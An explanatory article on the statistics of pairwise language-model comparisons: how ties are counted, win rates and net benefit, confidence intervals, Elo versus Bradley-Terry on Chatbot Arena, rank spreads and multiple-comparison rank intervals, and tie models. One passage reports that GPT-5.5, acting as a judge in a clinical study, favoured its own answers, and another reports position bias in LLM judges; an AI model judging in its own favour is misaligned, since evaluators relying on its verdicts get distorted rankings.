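# Ties, rater disagreement and uncertainty in pairwise comparisons of language models

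## What a pairwise comparison records and how votes become a score

In a pairwise comparison of language models, a person or another language model judges two answers to the same prompt, and researchers record a preference or a tie. They collect hundreds of these judgments, sometimes millions, use them to calculate a score for each model, and rank the models by score. The best-known chatbot leaderboard uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

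Research on alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend, often uses pairwise comparison because its questions rarely have an answer key. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether a reply to someone in distress was kind enough. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts alignment among the domains without a ground truth for this reason, and notes that training in such domains also relies on preference judgments. *VC-Soup* (2026), which presents a way of aligning one model to several values at once, uses GPT-4 to compare the method's answers with those of its rivals. It counts the wins, ties and losses, and takes a higher win rate to mean stronger alignment.

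### From prompt to vote

The largest public source of votes is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and can continue the conversation before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names do not count towards the ranking. The site asks for a comparison rather than a grade because its many visitors would not apply one grading standard consistently.

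Voters choose one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, tie, or both are bad. A vote for one of the answers is called a decisive vote. Decisive votes and ties compare the two answers with each other, while a both-bad vote compares them with the voter's own standard of what is acceptable. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that this standard changes over time. They studied 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Both-bad votes made up about 17% of the total, and their share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

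Some analyses count both-bad votes as ties. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people play two browser games that AI coding agents built for the same task, counts either vote as half a win for each side. On data like Arena's, this would pull the stronger model's win rate slightly towards 50% as people became pickier, even though nobody had changed their mind about which model was better.

The raters who cast the votes can also be specialists. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 practising American physicians compared answers from three general-purpose models and from OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool whose maker also ran the survey. The physicians saw the two answers in random order, without the systems' names, and marked a five-point scale from "A is much better" through "About equal" to "B is much better".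 The main analysis ignores the strength of the preference and counts both "somewhat better" and "much better" as a win.

An LLM judge is a language model that votes in place of a person, following instructions written in ordinary text. The instructions in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) tell the judge to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, to ignore the order and length of the answers, to give a brief explanation, and to finish with A or B for the better answer or C for a tie.

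Telling a judge to ignore the order of the answers does not stop the order from affecting its vote, and the reply options also affect what the vote records. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges choose between summaries of 200 news articles and showed them every pair in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they chose the same position in both orders, and therefore different summaries, on 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Together, adding an "Equal" option and having the judge reflect on each criterion separately cut the disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

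A judge with a tie option may rarely use it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could answer A, B or tie on 7,000 pairs and called a tie on 3.9% of them. When Feng and colleagues' physicians compared the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, about 45% of the votes were ties. The tasks differ, so the gap is only suggestive, and calling few ties is not always a fault. In the GPT-5 study, there were 3,662 pairs where the model had given both answers the same score when grading them separately, but the reference standard favoured one. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it picked a winner almost every time and reached 78.5% accuracy.

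### Four win rates from the same 1,000 votes

Suppose that in 1,000 votes between models A and B, A wins 400, B wins 340, and 260 are ties. This is a realistic number of votes, since Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000, spread over many opponents, before a model can appear on the leaderboard. A's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, depends on how the 260 ties are treated.

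| How the ties count | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| As losses: wins / all votes | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Dropped: wins / decisive votes | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| Half-win rule: (wins + half the ties) / all votes | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| As wins: (wins + ties) / all votes | 66.0% | 60.0% |

All of these figures are correct, and authors can report any of them as a "win rate". Most readers take 50% as the line between winning and losing, which is right only if the two models' rates add up to 100%, as they do when ties are dropped or split. Counting ties as wins can make a small lead look large. For example, if A wins or ties 66% of the time, B might win or tie 60% of the time. Counting ties as losses can make the leading model appear to lose. On accuracy, Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in only 14.7%, and the rest were ties.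 Splitting the ties puts OpenEvidence at about 65%, and dropping them puts it at about 75%.

The win difference avoids the problem. It is wins minus losses, divided by all votes, so zero means that wins and losses are equal. For A and B it is (400 − 340)/1,000, or 6 percentage points in A's favour. It carries the same information as the half-win rate, which is always 50% plus half the win difference. Feng and colleagues use it as their main measure. In medical statistics it is called net benefit, and Matsouaka and Coles (2020), in *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit*, warn against calculating it from decisive votes alone. For A and B, that would give 54.1 − 45.9, or about 8 points, instead of 6.

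How much this matters in practice depends on where ties occur, and they occur mostly between models that are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough* (2026) measures the preference margin, which is a model's share of the decisive votes minus one half (4.1 points for A), and then recomputes it with ties included. Pairs of models with higher tie rates tended to have smaller margins (correlation −0.575). The 10th percentile of the margins was 0.133 with ties dropped, 0.105 under the half-win rule, and 0.093 when every tie counted against one fixed member of the pair. A study would need 186 votes to have a 90% chance of detecting a margin of 0.133, and 300 votes for a margin of 0.105.

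### The interval and the test

Another 1,000 votes would not split exactly 400, 340 and 260. A 95% confidence interval expresses this: it is a range from a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest version takes the estimate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. With ties dropped, the standard error is that of any proportion,

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.541 \times 0.459}{740}} = 0.018,$$

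and the interval runs from 50.5% to 57.6%. Under the half-win rule each vote is worth 1, ½ or 0 to A. The variance of those values is 0.465 (the mean of their squares) minus 0.53², or 0.184. The standard error is therefore √(0.184/1,000) = 0.014, and the interval runs from 50.3% to 55.7%. Both calculations treat the votes as independent. Both also rely on a normal approximation, which is fine for 1,000 votes near 50% and poor for small samples or very lopsided results.

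Neither interval contains 50%, and that is no coincidence. The standard test of whether two models are equally likely to win uses only the wins W and the losses L. Matsouaka and Coles derive it as

$$Z = \frac{W - L}{\sqrt{W + L}} = \frac{400 - 340}{\sqrt{740}} = 2.21.$$

If the models were equally good, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 2.7% of the time. The formula does not include the number of ties. If there had been 2,600 ties instead of 260, Z would still be 2.21 and the dropped-ties win rate would still be 54.1%, but the half-win rate would fall to 50.9%. With two models, the tie rule almost entirely affects how large A's lead appears, rather than whether A is ahead.

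Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Win statistics (win ratio, win odds, and net benefit)*, show the same thing for clinical trials. The ratio of wins to losses and the same ratio with ties split evenly give nearly equal test statistics, but the version with split ties always lies closer to "no effect" and has the narrower interval. The two ratios can differ widely. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* cites the TRILUMINATE trial, where the treatment's ratio of wins to losses was 1.48 without the ties and 1.28 with them, and calls the higher figure a marked overestimate. That makes sense if a tie means that the treatment made no difference to that pair of patients. It is less clear for chatbots, because a tie can also come from a rater who did not read closely, and such a tie is little evidence about the models.

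### The Bradley-Terry model

With two models a win rate is enough. With fifty it is not, because a model that happened to meet strong opponents will have a low win rate for that reason alone. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each model one score, *s*, and making the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

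The logarithm of A's odds of beating B equals *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>. If A's score is 1.0 above C's and B's is 0.4 above C's, the predicted log-odds that A beats B are 0.6, even if no rater compared A and B directly.

To find the scores, an analyst writes down the probability that the model assigns to the votes actually cast, known as the likelihood, and looks for the scores that make it as large as possible:

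$$L = \prod_{\text{decisive votes}} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})}}$$

For the 1,000 votes on A and B, this product is *p*<sup>400</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>340</sup>, where *p* is the probability that A wins. It peaks at *p* = 400/740, or 54.1%, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(400/340) = 0.163. The basic formula doesn't account for ties. An analyst can leave them out, as here, or count each one as half a win for each side, which changes the exponents to 530 and 470 and the score difference to 0.120. Some extensions of the formula add a separate parameter for ties.

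Platforms do not show all pairs equally often. Arena has deliberately collected more votes on closely matched models, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would pick that pair. *3D GameDev Arena* uses the same kind of weighting and converts its scores into expected win rates against an average opponent, which are easier to read. It also reports the raw share of comparisons each model won.

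The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every model's score leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so the votes don't determine where the scale begins, and the analyst has to choose a reference point. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero. *What Wins a Vote* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, sets the average at 1,000. A score of 1,250 therefore can't be interpreted without the other scores on the same list, and scores from different leaderboards are not comparable.

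Most leaderboards also stretch the scale, following a convention from the Elo ratings of chess players in which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. To turn a win rate *p* into a gap in points:

$$\text{gap} = 400 \times \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A's 54.1% becomes a lead of 28 points, and the 53% from the half-win rule becomes a lead of 21. Their intervals become roughly 3 to 54 points and 2 to 39 points. *What Wins a Vote* notes that the factor of 400 changes neither the fitted probabilities nor the order of the models. It does change how the result looks, because a lead of 28 points seems more solid than winning 54 of every 100 decisive votes, even though the two are equivalent.

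### Which votes, which raters, which prompts

The interval from 50.5% to 57.6% covers one kind of uncertainty, which comes from chance variation in the votes. Collecting more votes reduces it. Even a single LLM judge contributes some of this variation, because it can give different verdicts on the same comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) puts the same comparison to the same judge repeatedly and defines the flip rate as one minus the share of the most common verdict. A judge that answers A seven times in ten, B twice and tie once has a flip rate of 0.3.

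More votes from the same raters don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters. Feng and colleagues had three LLM judges make the same comparisons as the physicians, using the same questions and answers. The judges mostly agreed with the physicians on which system was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5's rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians', on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, and GPT-5.5 notably favored its own answers. A million more votes from GPT-5.5 would have given very narrow intervals around scores that reflected only GPT-5.5's judgments. Agreement coefficients help assess this problem by measuring how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce.

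Votes on the same prompt are not independent, since an easy or odd question affects all of them, and neither are votes from the same rater. Feng and colleagues therefore built their main intervals by resampling whole questions. They drew questions at random with replacement, kept every vote on each one, recomputed the win difference, and repeated this many times. As a check, they also resampled by physician. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win difference over the other systems was 24.7 points, with an interval from 18.4 to 30.8. That interval accounts only for variation among questions like those sampled, which physicians typed into OpenEvidence during one week of June 2026. On questions from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the win difference was 14.1 points. Some of the drop may be chance, since the study included only 187 HealthBench questions, but resampling the OpenEvidence questions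 could not have revealed the part caused by using a different kind of question.

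## Chatbot Arena's move from Elo to Bradley-Terry and to ranges of ranks

When Chiang and colleagues launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023, they ranked models with online Elo, the method chess federations use to update a player's rating after each game. The first leaderboard drew on about 4,700 votes and ranked nine models, from Vicuna-13B at 1,169 points down to StableLM at 858. They chose Elo because it doesn't need votes on every pair, can place a new model after relatively few comparisons, and gives a single order. They replaced it with the Bradley-Terry model that December, largely because the Elo ratings were unstable.

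### Online Elo and the order of the votes

Before each vote, the Bradley-Terry formula, on the 400-point scale, turns the current ratings into an expected score for A:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the vote, A's rating moves in proportion to the error in that expectation:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here S<sub>A</sub> is 1 if A wins, 0 if A loses and ½ if they tie, and B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The K-factor K limits how far one vote can move a rating. In chess it is typically 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints code from Arena's notebook that sets K to 4.

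Suppose A and B both start with Elo ratings of 1,000, K is 32, and each model wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A's expected score is now 0.546, so it loses 17.5 points when B wins the second vote, and it finishes at 998.5. If A loses first and then wins, it finishes at 1,001.5. The votes are the same in both cases, but the model that won last has the higher rating. A Bradley-Terry fit uses only the totals, one win each, and gives the models equal scores.

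A difference of three points hardly matters, but more votes don't remove the problem. Between two equally good models, each vote moves the gap in ratings by about K points in one direction or the other, with only a weak pull back towards zero. Approximating the expected-score formula as a straight line near 50% gives the gap a long-run standard deviation of about 13√K points, or roughly 75 points at K = 32 and 26 at K = 4. In the earlier example, winning 54.1% of decisive votes corresponded to a lead of only 28 points.

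Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, measured this instability with simulated votes. They fixed the chance that model A beats model B, drew 1,000 results, and computed the ratings from the same results in different orders. They also varied K from 1 to 64. When A had a 60% chance of winning, the ratings were stable. Near 50%, ratings from a single order could rank the weaker model first, and a larger K made the instability worse. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders largely removed the instability.

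Human votes gave similar results. Flan-T5-XXL won 64% of its comparisons with a smaller model from the same family, and it stayed ahead across the settings. Dolly 7B won only 51% of its comparisons with Dolly 12B, and the two models' ratings were volatile when the votes were processed in a single order. They became stable only with 100 orders and a relatively small K.

A very small K can also rank models wrongly. In one simulation with three models, A had a 75% chance of beating B, and B had a 51% chance of beating C. With K = 1, ratings averaged over 100 orders of the matches put C 19 points above B, while K = 16 correctly put B 8 points ahead. Boubdir and colleagues suggest that K = 1 updates the ratings too slowly.

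Shuffling the order of the votes also adds no new votes. If A's true chance of winning is 51%, B will win more than half of 1,000 comparisons about a quarter of the time. When that happens, neither Elo ratings, however many orders are averaged, nor a Bradley-Terry fit can show that A is better.

### The Bradley-Terry fit of December 2023

Chiang and colleagues had already tried both remedies, tuning K and averaging the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. These remedies gave stable scores but confidence intervals that were too wide, as the team explained when it switched to Bradley-Terry. The intervals came from the spread of ratings across the shuffles, so they measured how much the ratings from a single run of online Elo could vary, whereas readers wanted to know how precisely the votes determined the average.

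Elo counts recent games more heavily because chess players improve and decline. A language model with fixed weights does not change, and Arena had the full history of votes, so it did not need to update ratings one vote at a time. By then Arena had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models.

The two methods are close relatives. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, show that each Elo update is one small step towards the scores that maximise the Bradley-Terry likelihood, based on a single vote. A full fit keeps adjusting the scores until the steps from all the votes cancel out. For each model, this means

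$$\sum_{\text{its votes}} (S - E) = 0,$$

so the number of wins that the scores predict equals the number it actually won, with Arena counting a tie as half a win. A sum comes out the same in any order.

Elo and Bradley-Terry gave very similar average ratings and put the models in almost the same order. The main improvement from the switch to Bradley-Terry was in the confidence intervals, which became visibly wider for new models with few votes.

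Elo and a fit to all the votes at once can still rank close models differently. Liu and colleagues reanalysed 4,321 early Arena votes on 20 models. Even when averaged over 1,000 shuffles of the votes, Elo ranked Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while the full fit ranked Vicuna higher. The two had beaten stronger models equally often, but Vicuna had lost less often to both stronger and weaker ones. Liu and colleagues attribute Koala's higher Elo rating to its many wins over weak opponents.

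The Bradley-Terry method assumes that a model stays the same, but companies sometimes change the models they serve online. Arena had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4. When Chiang and colleagues separated them, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that corresponds to the March version winning 57% of the time. But Arena had retired the March version in June, so the two had faced different opponents and perhaps different users. Chiang and colleagues couldn't tell whether people preferred the older model, so they put it back on the site to collect new votes.

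Some researchers now report both methods. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) computes Elo ratings from the verdicts of LLM judges and adds a Bradley-Terry fit because the fit doesn't depend on the order of updates.

### Unreliable raters and uneven numbers of votes

A Bradley-Terry fit treats all raters alike. Liu and colleagues' own method, am-ELO, also estimates how reliable each one is, by multiplying the difference in scores by a number θ for rater *k*:

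$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_k (s_A - s_B)}}$$

A rater with a large θ nearly always picks the model with the higher score. A θ near zero means the votes look random, and a negative θ means they tend to go against the overall ranking. When Liu and colleagues corrupted some raters' votes in simulations, am-ELO's rankings were about 30% as inconsistent as those from the other methods.

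On real votes, the method improved predictions only slightly. A measure of how well they separate wins from losses (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.750 to 0.758. The method also needs many votes from each rater. Liu and colleagues required at least 50, and only 42 raters had cast that many, although the original data came from 13,000 IP addresses. A low θ can mean either that a rater is careless or that they have unusual taste.

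Another problem is that some models have far more votes than others. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) compared four ranking methods in *Ranking Unraveled* and recommended Glicko for large datasets with this imbalance. Glicko gives each competitor a rating and a rating deviation, which measures the rating's uncertainty and shrinks as results come in. Ratings with a large deviation move in bigger steps, and results against an opponent with a large deviation count for less. A result against an opponent with a deviation of 50 points gets a weight of 0.99, compared with 0.67 for a deviation of 350.

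The researchers, at the University of Michigan, used two datasets. One had 244,978 Arena comparisons of 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 per model. The other, SLAM, had 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, with between 501 and 529 per model. They fitted each method to 75% of the data and predicted how many comparisons each model would win in the rest. They scored the predictions with F1, which is 1 when predicted and actual wins match. They also counted how often the ranking kept the order of three models when the first beat the second in most of their comparisons and the second did the same against the third.

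| Method | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 68.2% | 52.5% |
| Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 | 77.3% | 56.7% |
| Markov chain (random walk between models) | 0.77 | 0.88 | 51.4% | 51.7% |

Elo made the best predictions on the Arena data, but Daynauth and colleagues advise against it because its results depended heavily on K. On SLAM, two runs that each averaged 10,000 shuffles ranked the same two models differently. Glicko predicted nearly as well as Elo and was much less sensitive to its settings, but it was worse than Bradley-Terry at keeping the order of three models. The recommendation therefore depends on which property matters more.

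The case against Bradley-Terry is weaker than the table suggests. Daynauth and colleagues say it overestimated strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo and blame the uneven data. But a Bradley-Terry fit matches each model's predicted wins to its actual wins in the data used for fitting, so it shouldn't badly overestimate wins in a random quarter of the same data. The overestimate may come from how the study treats ties. Its Elo update counts a tie as half a win, while its Bradley-Terry formula includes only wins and losses. Scores fitted without ties would predict too many wins if the test counted ties among the comparisons.

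A model with few votes can still get a misleadingly high score by luck. Arena has kept Bradley-Terry and relies on intervals to show how uncertain such scores are.

### How Arena calculates its intervals

Arena first used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in its Bradley-Terry scores. It resampled the votes, much as Feng and colleagues resampled questions, and refitted all the scores each time. In the simplest version, the middle 95% of a model's refitted scores form its interval. The repeated fitting takes a lot of computing.

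A formula can produce an interval from a single fit. It starts with how sharply the likelihood falls as the scores move away from their best values. The sharper the fall, the more precisely the votes determine the scores. The "sandwich" version then adjusts for how much the individual errors, S − E, actually vary. With enough votes, this keeps the intervals valid even if one score per model doesn't describe the win rates perfectly. Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared sandwich intervals with a form of bootstrap in simulations and chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples.

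In December 2025 LMArena, as Arena was then called, published its ranking code as a Python package, Arena-Rank, which it said powered all of its leaderboards. The package calculates intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap. Together with other changes, this made it more than 30 times faster than the old code. It also reweights the data so that models with fewer votes are treated fairly.

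In the sample output in the documentation for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1,124.07 and a variance of 10.85. Its margin is therefore 1.96 × √10.85 = 6.46 points, which gives the printed interval of 1,117.61 to 1,130.53. An earlier preview of the same model has a variance of 65.67 and a margin of 15.9 points.

### From score intervals to rank spreads

Until November 2025 the leaderboard turned these intervals into one rank per model, and it was an optimistic one: one plus the number of models that were clearly better. LMArena then replaced it with two pieces of information. The raw rank is the model's position by score. The rank spread runs from its best to its worst plausible rank:

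- Best rank: one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- Worst rank: one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end.

Take four invented models, where Cedar is new and has few votes:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Old rank | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1,510 | 1,505–1,515 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
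| Birch | 1,502 | 1,497–1,507 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Cedar | 1,490 | 1,470–1,510 | 1 | 3 | 1–4 |
| Elm | 1,480 | 1,475–1,485 | 3 | 4 | 3–4 |

No model's interval lies entirely above Cedar's, so Cedar's best rank is 1. All three other models have an upper end above 1,470, so its worst rank is 4. The old display would have shown Cedar as joint first despite scoring 20 points below Ash, mainly because it had so few votes. LMArena said it made the change because the old method favoured models with uncertain scores.

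LMArena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this can mislead. Ash could be third if Birch and Cedar were both better than it, and Elm could be third if it were better than Cedar, so their spreads overlap. Yet Ash's whole interval lies 20 points above Elm's. Scores are a better way to compare two particular models.

### Why overlapping intervals can hide a real difference

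Even the score intervals are a conservative guide. Suppose that two scores are independent and each has a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points. The intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are more than 10 points apart. But it is unlikely that one score is far too high while the other is far too low, so the uncertainty in the difference is less than the sum of the two margins:

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1$$

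A gap of more than about 7 points is therefore statistically significant in a standard test at the 5% level. Ash and Birch are 8 points apart, so their difference is significant even though their intervals overlap and the rank-spread rule allows either to be first. If the models were equal, a gap of 10 points or more would occur about 0.6% of the time.

The rule is less strict when one interval is much wider than the other. For margins of 5 and 20 points, the intervals separate at a gap of 25 points, and the test needs 20.6. Scores from one Bradley-Terry fit are also not fully independent, because all the votes help determine them together. An exact test uses their covariance too:

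$$\operatorname{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \operatorname{Var}(s_A) + \operatorname{Var}(s_B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

A positive covariance makes smaller gaps detectable, and a negative one means that the gap has to be larger.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Stricter tests are useful when ranking many models. Finding one model's rank among 45 takes 44 comparisons, and if each has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is much higher. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build rank intervals that account for this. They test whether each other model is better or worse than the one being ranked. The model's best rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

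They control the errors with Holm's procedure, which sorts the 44 p-values (the probabilities of results at least this extreme if there were no difference) from smallest to largest. With 2.5% allowed for errors in each direction, the smallest must be below 0.025/44, the next below 0.025/43, and so on, until one fails. For two independent scores with margins of 5 points, the first threshold requires a gap of about 11.7 points. When nine comparisons remain, the required gap is 10 points, the same as under Arena's simpler rule that the intervals must not overlap. The two methods can therefore give the same answer, although Arena's rule was not designed to correct for many comparisons.

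Neuhof and Benjamini tried this on Arena's public set of 140,000 votes, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each. They took the scores and covariances from Arena's own method and counted both-bad votes as ties. Their rank intervals were identical to Arena's rank spreads for 23 models, wider for 21, and narrower for one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first under both methods. The differences were mostly further down the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had a rank spread of 27 to 32 and a corrected interval of 25 to 35.

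In the same data, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are a real case like Ash and Elm. Their rank spreads, 2 to 7 and 4 to 8 respectively, overlap, but o3's score interval lies more than six points above Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

Each corrected interval is guaranteed to contain its model's true rank with at least 95% probability, so among 45 models, up to about two intervals would still be expected to miss. The guarantee also doesn't cover a model chosen because it ranked first. Chiang and colleagues (2024) used a stronger standard, building one joint confidence set for all the scores so that, with high probability, no model would be ranked worse than its true rank.

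Bootstrapping the ranks directly can produce intervals that miss the true ranks too often. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, where nominal coverage ranged from 90% to 98%, the bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time on average when some models were exactly tied, compared with 98% for intervals based on Holm's procedure. Tied models almost never get identical scores in a sample, and resampling tends to reproduce whatever order chance gave them. This is most likely to matter for near-copies, such as two versions of the same model.

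More data can narrow all of these intervals, but it can't remove real differences between tasks. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore also calculate prediction intervals, which estimate where a model would rank on a new task of the same kind. They applied the method to 15 language models on MMLU, a test with 57 subjects. The models formed clear groups in high school macroeconomics, but in abstract algebra their rank intervals overlapped almost completely. More algebra questions could help separate the models in algebra, but wouldn't necessarily make a model's rank in a new subject easier to predict, because a model can be better at one subject than another.

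## One set of Arena votes under five treatments of ties

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways to handle ties in a Bradley-Terry fit, using 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 models. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. The five treatments were Arena's half-win rule, dropping the ties, two older formulas that give ties a probability of their own, and a new "factored" model in which some pairs are more prone to ties than others. The choice greatly affected how well the formulas predicted ties, but it hardly affected which models ranked highest.

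### Dropping or splitting the ties

Dropping the ties and fitting the formula to the decisive votes assumes that the ties hold no information about the gap between the models, so that undecided raters, if forced to choose, would have split in the same proportion as everyone else. In the running example, with 400 wins for A, 340 for B and 260 ties, dropping the ties gives A a lead of 28.2 points.

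The half-win rule treats every tie as evidence that the models are equal, so each tie pulls their scores together. It does not model when raters call ties. A's lead falls to 20.9 points. For close models, the half-win lead is almost exactly the dropped-ties lead multiplied by the share of decisive votes (28.2 × 0.74 = 20.9).

### Rao-Kupper: a threshold for noticing a difference

Rao and Kupper published their formula in 1967. It assumes that a rater perceives some difference between the two answers, which varies from vote to vote around the true gap in scores. The rater names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold η, and otherwise calls a tie. Writing π for a model's strength (e raised to the power of its score) and ν for e raised to the power of η, the probabilities are

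$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \nu\pi_B}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_B}{\nu\pi_A + \pi_B},$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\pi_A\pi_B(\nu^2 - 1)}{(\pi_A + \nu\pi_B)(\nu\pi_A + \pi_B)}.$$

With ν = 1 the threshold is zero, ties disappear, and the formula is Bradley-Terry again.

The example can be solved by hand. A wins 40% of all votes, so π<sub>A</sub>/(νπ<sub>B</sub>) must equal 40/60. B wins 34%, so π<sub>B</sub>/(νπ<sub>A</sub>) must equal 34/66. Dividing the first equation by the second removes ν:

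$$\left(\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}\right)^2 = \frac{40/60}{34/66} = 1.294$$

A is therefore 1.138 times as strong as B, a lead of 22.4 points. Multiplying the two equations instead gives ν = 1.71, which puts the threshold at about 93 points, or about four times the gap between the models. Raters call a tie whenever the difference they perceive, in either direction, is smaller than this threshold.

The Rao-Kupper result is close to the half-win figure because both methods average the same two win rates for A, which are 40% if ties count as losses and 66% if they count as wins. The half-win rule averages the percentages, while Rao-Kupper averages their log-odds.

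### Davidson: ties that leave the odds alone

Davidson's formula, from 1970, starts from an assumption about choice: adding another option should not change the odds between the existing ones. If raters without a tie button would prefer A to B by 400 to 340, they should still do so, among the votes that name a winner, once they have one. The tie gets a weight proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

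$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}$$

The odds of A over B are π<sub>A</sub>/π<sub>B</sub> whatever the value of ν, so A's lead is 28.2 points, the same as when the ties are dropped. The tie parameter ν is 260/√(400 × 340), or 0.71. It enters the model differently from Rao-Kupper's ν, so the two values are not comparable.

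With more than two models and a single tie parameter ν, Davidson no longer gives the same scores as dropping the ties. At the best-fitting scores, each model's predicted wins plus half its predicted ties equal its actual wins plus half its actual ties, so a tie against a much stronger opponent raises a model's score.

Both formulas imply that ties become rarer as the gap grows, but at different speeds. With the parameters from the running example, they predict these tie rates:

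| Gap in scores | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| 100 points | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| 200 points | 19.4% | 23.1% |
| 400 points | 9.0% | 16.9% |

The tie rate hardly moves over the first 100 points.

### Factored ties: a different tie rate for each pair

A single tie parameter implies the same tie rate for any two pairs of models with the same score gap, but in Arena's votes the tie rates of such pairs differ. Ameli and colleagues report errors of more than 10% when they applied the original Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas to ties.

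Giving each of the 3,455 pairs in the data its own parameter would fit the observed ties perfectly but would also fit the noise. The factored model is a compromise. It replaces η with a value for each pair,

$$\eta_{ij} = g_i \cdot \phi_j + g_j \cdot \phi_i,$$

where *g*<sub>i</sub> is a list of *k* numbers fitted for model *i*, and φ<sub>i</sub> is a list of *k* fixed numbers taken from a table of cosines. The assumption is that a pair's tendency to tie is the sum of a contribution from each member. The resulting ν<sub>ij</sub> then goes into either the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson formula. In the running example there is only one pair, and so only one tie rate to explain, and the factored versions give the same leads as the originals, 22.4 and 28.2 points.

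The fixed numbers depend on each model's position in the list, so reordering the list could change the fit when there are few factors.

Ameli and colleagues measured the error in the predicted number of ties for each pair, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. They did this on the data used for fitting, and again after fitting to 90% of the data and predicting the remaining 10%. These are the results for the versions without other extensions:

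| Tie factors (*k*) | Parameters | Rao-Kupper, fitted data | Rao-Kupper, held-out data | Davidson, fitted data | Davidson, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tie parameter | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 258 | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 20 | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

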